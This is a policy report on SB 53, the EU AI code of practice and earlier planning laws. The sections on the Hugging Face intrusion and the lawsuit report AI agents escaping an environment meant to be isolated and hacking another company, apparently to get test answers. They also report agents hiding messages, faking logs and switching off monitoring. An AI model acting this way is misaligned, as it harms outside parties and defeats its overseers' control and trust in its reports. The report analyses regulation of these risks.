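The main advantage of the computing threshold is that a company can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do. But computing power is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. If a developer learns to train equally capable models with computing power below the threshold, the framework and release report requirements won't apply to those models, even at a company that the law otherwise covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions.

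The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Some companies had set even higher thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focused on harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

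### The framework and the missing adequacy standard

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting and testing capability thresholds, applying safeguards, protecting unreleased model weights, using outside assessors, responding to incidents, and managing the risk that a model used internally evades oversight.

The developer must then follow the framework it wrote. That makes SB 53 stricter than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which lets firms ignore their own plans. But no clause requires the framework to be adequate. For example, the company must describe how it "approaches" using outside assessors, and it could presumably comply by writing that it consults them when its safety team thinks they would help. The company must also describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model, but it judges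 adequacy by thresholds and safeguards that it chose itself. The Legislature says in its opening findings that safety depends partly on developers taking due care, but no later clause makes due care a duty.

The law is stricter about changes. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When frameworks were voluntary, some companies weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, which is now illegal for large developers. They can still weaken their commitments, and on a literal reading of the law, they could change one, release a model under the new terms, and publish the change up to 30 days after making it.

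### Reports, incidents and whistleblowers

Developers must publish the release report before or at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no time to object. They can include the information in the system card, the technical report that developers commonly publish with a new model. The law encourages but doesn't require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The default is every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule". The law exempts the summaries from California's public records act, so neither the public nor rival firms can obtain them. The summaries therefore give firms no reason to compete on safety.

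Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the same office:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

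Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names. Its staff will need to understand the reports they receive, and the office has hired at least one of the researchers who wrote *Trust but Verify*.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has violated SB 53. If a worker shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Large developers must give monthly updates to anyone who uses their anonymous channel, and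 must share the disclosures with their officers and directors each quarter. These rules are important because the law doesn't provide for inspections, so employees may be the only people who know both what the company promised in its framework and what it does. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a broken promise has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Investigators could later use that text as evidence, but the law gives nobody a routine right to see it.

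The ban on false statements exempts anything a company said in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exemption.

Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which depend on how severe the violation was. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, the smallest that the state can fine under SB 53, and far less for the leading developers. ARI makes the more serious objection that the state has no systematic way of finding violations and must depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

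### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute arose about a month after the law took effect. A watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity.

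The argument was about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers models rated High in cybersecurity. Among the safeguards for these models, OpenAI required protections against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, before "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But in a neighbouring column on the risks these safeguards address, OpenAI wrote that models able to get past its technical controls could undermine its other safety work "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

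The Midas Project read the safeguards entry literally, as requiring safeguards for any model with a High rating, which GPT-5.3-Codex had. OpenAI responded in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, and that it would make this clearer in future versions.

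The text supports the critics' reading. The words about autonomy explain why one risk is serious, and nothing in the table links them to the requirement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, had interpreted the entry the same way as the Midas Project ten months before the dispute, though its summary ended with the word "probably". OpenAI can point to a separate entry on long-range autonomy, which suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any category. This gives some support to the idea that OpenAI had linked the safeguards to autonomy all along.

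Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone had to establish whether the model could work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its internal experts. The evidence in its system card was mixed. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult security work over tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

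The interpretation mattered because OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had met the stricter requirement. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but it checked that use only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that these checks could not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard of the kind of formal report its framework requires for internal use.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

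To win a case, the attorney general would first have had to persuade a court to reject OpenAI's reading of its own sentence. SB 53 does not specify who settles such disputes. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, but California has not. If the court accepted OpenAI's narrower reading, the attorney general would then have needed to prove that the model had an ability that has no accepted test, using evidence held largely by OpenAI. It would have been even harder to prove that OpenAI misled the public about its compliance, because OpenAI could argue that it had acted in good faith.

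OpenAI clarified its own unclear rule in its own favour, in the document that announced the model in question, whereas a regulator's clarification would apply to every developer. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the episode was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly". Other developers also learned from the dispute that an exact promise is easier to break than a vague one.

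### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Hundreds of these agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing services.

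OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The official was clearly right about most of the legal definition. Nobody stole OpenAI's model weights. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The rule on deception is a closer call. The research nonprofit METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The rule exempts only evaluations designed to draw out deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skills. Mission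 Local describes the exemption more broadly, as covering any incident during an evaluation. Whether the rule applies may therefore depend on whether the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". That swarms of agents escaped, attacked a company and tampered with their logs seems to be at least some evidence of such a risk.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because incident reports are confidential.

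Almost everything the public knows about the July attack comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and investigators who worked on OpenAI's terms. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it does not show whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, which is the most important question under SB 53.

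The attorney general could have pursued that question even without a reportable incident, because breaking a framework is a separate violation. There were grounds to ask, since OpenAI had argued in February that the safeguards against misalignment applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, and the agents in July had operated for days. Johnston made this point when he asked where those safeguards were now. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, also quoted experts who thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards.

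The wording again gave OpenAI room for interpretation. One way for a model to reach a Critical rating is to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and turn them into working attacks, and Johnston accepted that the flaws used in July might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer the question directly, and it rated no model Critical until September.

It had also become less clear which of OpenAI's promises California could enforce. In February, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding under SB 53, but in July he called the framework a voluntary commitment. Between those statements, OpenAI published its separate document on how it complies with Californian and European law. If that document is now the framework SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, the company could break a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework without violating that requirement. Rebecca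 Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business arm in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both laws are far older than SB 53, which neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions.

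OpenAI's public safety claims are central to that case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while knowing that the models could behave destructively and deceptively. He says OpenAI removed protections during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under SB 53, such a failure is itself a violation if the policy is the company's official framework. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta uses the alleged failure as evidence that OpenAI misled people.

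According to Xinhua, Bonta also contends that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 such incidents. He accuses the company of obstruction as well. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

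OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also promised to keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents support the claim that the problem is common, but they aren't evidence against the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

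Under the older laws, unlike SB 53, the attorney general doesn't have to show that anything close to a catastrophe occurred or settle which document counts as OpenAI's framework. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas Bonta is using the older laws to ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. The older laws' penalties are much smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. The total will depend on how the court counts violations.

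If the nuisance claim succeeds, the court will have to decide which precautions OpenAI should take. The judge would then be setting a standard for adequate precautions, which the Legislature avoided doing in SB 53, though only for one company and after an accident. As the deception claim shows, a prosecutor can also compare a company's conduct with the precautions it advertises, whether or not an AI law requires it to publish them.

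### Pressure to strengthen the law

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack, and Calvin argues that it would have started work on mandatory audits sooner. Audits might have helped show whether OpenAI followed its own procedures. It is less certain that they would have prevented the attack, because it began with flaws that OpenAI's own staff had missed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. Newsom's office said in response to the criticism that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

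OpenAI's leaders, who had fought SB 1047, also called for a stronger SB 53 after the attack. They may have changed their minds about the danger, but they also have commercial reasons to support tougher rules. OpenAI is already paying for new monitoring and containment, and a law requiring the same of everyone would raise costs for rivals that have spent less. One way to tell these motives apart is to see whether OpenAI also supports provisions that would hurt it, such as a duty to report every loss of control, including those it has not made public.

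Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to build up the outside expertise needed to assess developers' claims. They add that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Any state that borrows California's definition of a critical safety incident would also have no right to a report of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

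## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Under European Union law, a regulator can question whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, whereas California's SB 53 lets the state punish a developer for breaking its own framework but does not require the framework to be adequate. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, can disagree with them. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to order changes and impose fines.

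### A short law, a long code and each firm's framework

The legal duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024. It covers models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that are specific to the most capable models, could spread widely and would have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

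- test it with methods that reflect the state of the art, including by attacking it;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks.

Article 55 does not specify which dangers to test for or how much risk may remain. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail and turns the article into ten commitments on safety and security. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code and revised it over nine months in response to comments from companies, civil society and other specialists.

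Each company that signs the code writes its own framework, choosing its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. METR has published a model framework, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the code but also on SB 53, so a developer could try to satisfy both with one document.

The code requires every framework to be at least "state-of-theart", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the practices that developers already accept as best. If one company invents a clearly better safeguard, the AI Office can therefore ask why its rivals have not matched it. Safeguards could then spread from firm to firm even if no customer or investor cared about them. A company with strong safeguards would also have a reason to publicise them, since its rivals might have to pay for something similar. But the field is so young that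 people can reasonably disagree about where the forefront is, and a rival can always reply that the new safeguard doesn't suit its model.

### One model from framework to release

A developer about to finish its most capable model yet must notify the Commission without delay that the model carries systemic risk. It then has four weeks to approve its framework, and must do so at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must receive the unredacted text within five business days of approval, so a developer that uses all the time allowed can deliver it about a week before launch.

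The developer next identifies the risks, which must include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also consider whether the model creates others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Unlike California's law, the code sets no minimum level of casualties or damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current American state law.

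For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could, and the code suggests that they need at least 20 business days for most risks. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate".

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set itself. For the compulsory risks, these criteria must include tiers of capability, much like Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie above the level the model has reached, and the developer must justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed an ability or users may get round its safeguards. If the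 risk is too high, the developer cannot go ahead until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

The developer sets out its reasoning in a model report, which resembles a safety case. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also contain all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can see for itself how the model behaved.

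Developers must give the AI Office the report by the day of release. If the Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately sends an interim version with the main justification. Developers don't have to wait for approval in either case, so people may be using a model for weeks before any official has read the full argument for its safety.

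After release, the developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its argument. For its most capable models, it must also do so at least every six months, with a few exceptions. When a serious incident occurs, the developer must send a first report within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

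### What outsiders can see and test

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text | A summary, where necessary |
| Model report | Full text, except where national security law requires redactions | A summary of the results and safeguards, where necessary |
| Incident reports | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Detailed records of the model's design and tests | On request | No duty to publish |

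The phrase "where necessary" gives developers a good deal of room. They have to publish summaries only as far as this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Large developers covered by SB 53 have to publish the framework itself, but the European code alone would give rivals and journalists less to compare. The AI Office is much better placed to compare developers because it receives every signatory's full report.

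The code is stricter than California about outside testing. Before release, independent evaluators must test the model for systemic risks alongside the developer's own staff. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or be under its control. California asks large developers only to describe how much they used outside evaluators.

One of the two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, meaning that it scores no higher on tests of dangerous abilities and creates no materially different danger. The earlier model must have completed the code's full process or have been on the market before July 2025. A developer can therefore use an older model that never went through the process as the comparison, provided it has no other reason to think that model's risks unacceptable. A company's most capable new model should rarely qualify, because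 it will usually score higher than its predecessors.

The other exception applies if a developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter more because few organisations can run such tests and the developer first judges who is qualified. The developer has to justify itself to the AI Office, but the model may already be on sale by then.

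After releasing the model, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the access rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Outsiders may therefore learn more from these evaluators than from the developer's own summary.

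### Who signed, who refused and what they gain

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral signed despite having been slow to publish the framework it promised in Seoul. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright chapter overreach.

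Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about outside testing, at least, since the Act itself does not require third-party evaluations, as CSIS notes. But Article 55 is so brief that almost any useful guidance would have to add to it.

Companies that sign the code get a ready-made way to show that they comply with the Act, which the European Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission also promised that for the first year, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of violating the Act. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only following official European technical standards,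 which are meant to replace the code once they exist, gives a company a legal presumption of compliance.

Article 55 binds Meta as well as the code's signatories. A company that does not sign the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It can choose different procedures and deadlines, but it must make the whole case for them itself. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, suggests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that such a company will have little room to set lower standards. He reports that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

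### Disputing a firm's justification

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about what OpenAI had promised, shows what this adds to a law that depends on publication. SB 53 gave the attorney general no way to object that the promise itself was too weak.

Under the European code, OpenAI would have to explain in its model report why the risk was acceptable without the disputed safeguards. The AI Office could accept OpenAI's reading of OpenAI's table and still find the explanation inadequate, perhaps because OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy. The Office could then ask for more samples of the model's behaviour, run its own tests, or require stronger safeguards. A narrow reading of the code would also be harder to defend, because signatories accept that the code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

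However, this adequacy standard is vague. Neither Article 55 nor the code sets a maximum level of risk, and the code defines an "appropriate" safeguard as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose. An official who thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is too high cannot cite a rule that sets the limit at one in ten thousand. If a company refuses to accept the objection, the AI Office will need technical evidence that the company's argument is wrong.

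### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

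The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that some developers received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*).

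Two recipients became known in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI, whose agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked three other outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews article and adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, a small example of a regulator refusing to accept a developer's own account.

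Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that come from "the development" of their models, and the signatories promised to manage risks throughout a model's life. If the exclusion applies, the AI Office may have no power over a dangerous model until its developer puts it on the market.

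The answer also determines whether OpenAI owed the AI Office a report. The code counts a serious cyberattack as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so on the broader view OpenAI had five days to report after learning of its agents' involvement. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

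In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, however, the requests were its only public enforcement action. It had announced no finding that a developer had broken Article 55, no order to change or withdraw a model, and no fine. Officials may have persuaded companies in private to strengthen their safeguards, but the Act's confidentiality rules would make that hard for outsiders to discover.

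The AI Omnibus, an amending law, mainly postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems and did not delay these powers. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. Developers have until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into compliance.

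### Whether the AI Office can judge the reports

To show that a model report is wrong, the AI Office needs biologists, security specialists and people skilled at drawing out what a model can do. The code gives an idea of the expertise needed, suggesting that a developer's own testers should have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published testing method, or three years' work in the field.

The AI Office could face a heavy workload even if the code covers few companies. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 developers. If each had one leading model and updated its report every six months, the AI Office would receive 10 to 30 reports a year. Each report would cover at least the four compulsory risks, so the office would have at least 40 to 120 risk analyses to read, before counting new releases and incidents. The number of developers may also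 grow. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to narrow the rules to the most advanced ones.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The drafters had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They praised the office's existing staff but said it needed to recruit faster and pay technical experts much more, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. They also warned that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier. The office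 has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the Commission said in July that it was expanding the team.

A few dozen specialists can look for gaps in the argument, read the random samples and rerun only the tests on which the developer's conclusion most depends. These checks should catch a careless report, as similar checks caught careless food-safety plans at American meat plants, but they may miss a danger that the developer's larger team overlooked or chose not to look for.

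Until August 2026, the AI Office also relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. Earlier that year, the Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at hacking. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Regnier said at the time that officials would make sure they got access, "if needed", once their powers took effect. The office can now compel a company to give it access to a model, but it still has to recruit enough people who can test one.

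## Required planning in pollution control and food safety

The AI laws are too new to show whether requiring firms to write safety programmes leads to safer products. Planning requirements in pollution control and food safety have a longer record. During the 1990s, 14 American states made factories plan how to cut their toxic chemicals, and by 2001 federal agencies required written safety plans from processors of seafood, meat, poultry and juice. Results in both fields can also be measured, since factories report the pounds of each chemical they release and laboratories can test chicken for *Salmonella*.

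There are few good measurements even in pollution control and food safety. The National Academies found that claims about the merits of different types of safety rule are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking. Some of the best research is on state laws on toxic chemicals.

### What a Massachusetts factory had to do

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 covers plants that use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. Each year, these plants must report how much of the chemical they use and how much they release. Federal law requires them to report only the releases, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in the Toxics Release Inventory.

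The plant must also write a plan and update it every two years. At a factory that cleans metal parts with trichloroethylene, a toxic solvent, for example, staff have to trace how much solvent enters the cleaning tank, how much escapes as vapour and how much ends up as waste. They add up what the company pays to buy, store and dispose of the solvent. Then they list ways to use less, such as a different cleaner, a sealed tank or a part that needs no degreasing, and judge whether each would work and save money. The plan records the changes the company has chosen, with a timetable. An authorised planner certifies the plan, which stays at the plant, and the state receives a summary.

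The company can still choose to change nothing, or abandon a change that it put in the plan.

Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, explain why such a weak-looking duty might work. Once the law forces a company to pay to look for savings, the company has every reason to make the changes that turn out to be profitable. Acushnet, a Massachusetts golf ball maker, once spent $20,000 a year on trichloroethylene but switched to a cheaper water-based cleaner that worked just as well, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction*. The company credited the Act with pushing it further, but it had already committed to this kind of planning when the Act passed, so it might have found the cleaner anyway.

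In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm that must act on whatever it finds may prefer not to look. Massachusetts plants do not have this reason to avoid looking, because they are free to ignore their plans. However, they also have no legal reason to adopt a precaution that costs them money and benefits only their neighbours.

### Bennear's comparison of 31,000 plants

Reported releases of the roughly 300 chemicals on the federal register fell by more than 45 per cent in the years after 1986, but many of the plants that contributed to this fall were in states with no planning law. Simply comparing releases before and after the planning laws would therefore greatly overstate their effect.

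Because 14 states adopted such laws and the others did not, Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could compare the change in releases at plants under a planning law with the change at plants elsewhere. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. In the final report of the larger Harvard research project that included her study, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller list what the comparison adjusted for: the environmental preferences of each state's residents, other regulations, the characteristics of plants and their parent firms, and trends over time unrelated to the laws.

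Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by 30 per cent more than other plants did, a difference that Coglianese and Nash put at nearly 60,000 pounds. The regulated plants were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less pollution. This makes the result more believable, because the purpose of the plans was to identify such changes.

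This is probably the strongest evidence that requiring firms to plan, without requiring a particular result, can change what they do. The regulator could not punish a plant for releasing more than its plan had promised, so enforcement of the plans' contents can't explain the fall in releases.

The 30 per cent figure covers planning and reporting together, so planning may not account for all of the improvement. The 14 states also made plants file public progress reports, and four required them to disclose their use of toxic chemicals every year as well as their releases. Stavins and Miller point out that annual reports make it easier to benchmark plants in an industry against one another, and they show in a theoretical model that this can produce improvements like those Bennear found. If this happened in these states, some of the gain came from comparison between firms, which is close to what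 supporters of a race to the top hope for.

A separate study, *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, gives some support to both explanations. It covers plants owned by S&P 500 companies from 1991 to 2001. Plants in states with reporting requirements and mandatory planning adopted more prevention measures, even where the state put little emphasis on toxic waste. Both requirements seem to have had the least effect at the plants with the most to learn. Planning had a larger effect at plants that had already practised pollution prevention, and reporting had a larger effect at plants whose environmental performance was already good.

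### What the plants' own figures can hide

The plants measured and reported their own releases, and regulators could rarely check the numbers. Even honest reporting could distort the record, because a plant could stop reporting a chemical once its use fell below the legal threshold.

Stavins and Miller illustrate the problem with a made-up plant that reports releasing 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because it has dropped just below the reporting threshold for the second. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495. If it still releases the second chemical at the old rate, the true total is 995 pounds. If those releases fell by 5 per cent, the average for all plants in the example, the total is 970 pounds. The plant may therefore report a fall of about half when its releases fell by only 0.5 to 3 per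 cent.

The researchers could estimate the size of this error in Massachusetts because plants there report how much of a chemical they use, and about a third of the plants that stop reporting a chemical explain why. Up to 40 per cent of the state's apparent decline in releases may have come from plants falling below the reporting threshold. Sorting plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest could have put them in the wrong group 45 per cent of the time.

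This weakens Bennear's result but doesn't overturn it. Plants in every state could fall below a threshold, so the error partly cancels out when comparing states. It doesn't cancel out if planning itself encouraged plants to reduce their chemical use to just below the threshold. Those plants would have used less of the chemical, as the Massachusetts law intended, but the reduction would have been much smaller than their reports suggested.

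### Bui's smaller estimates

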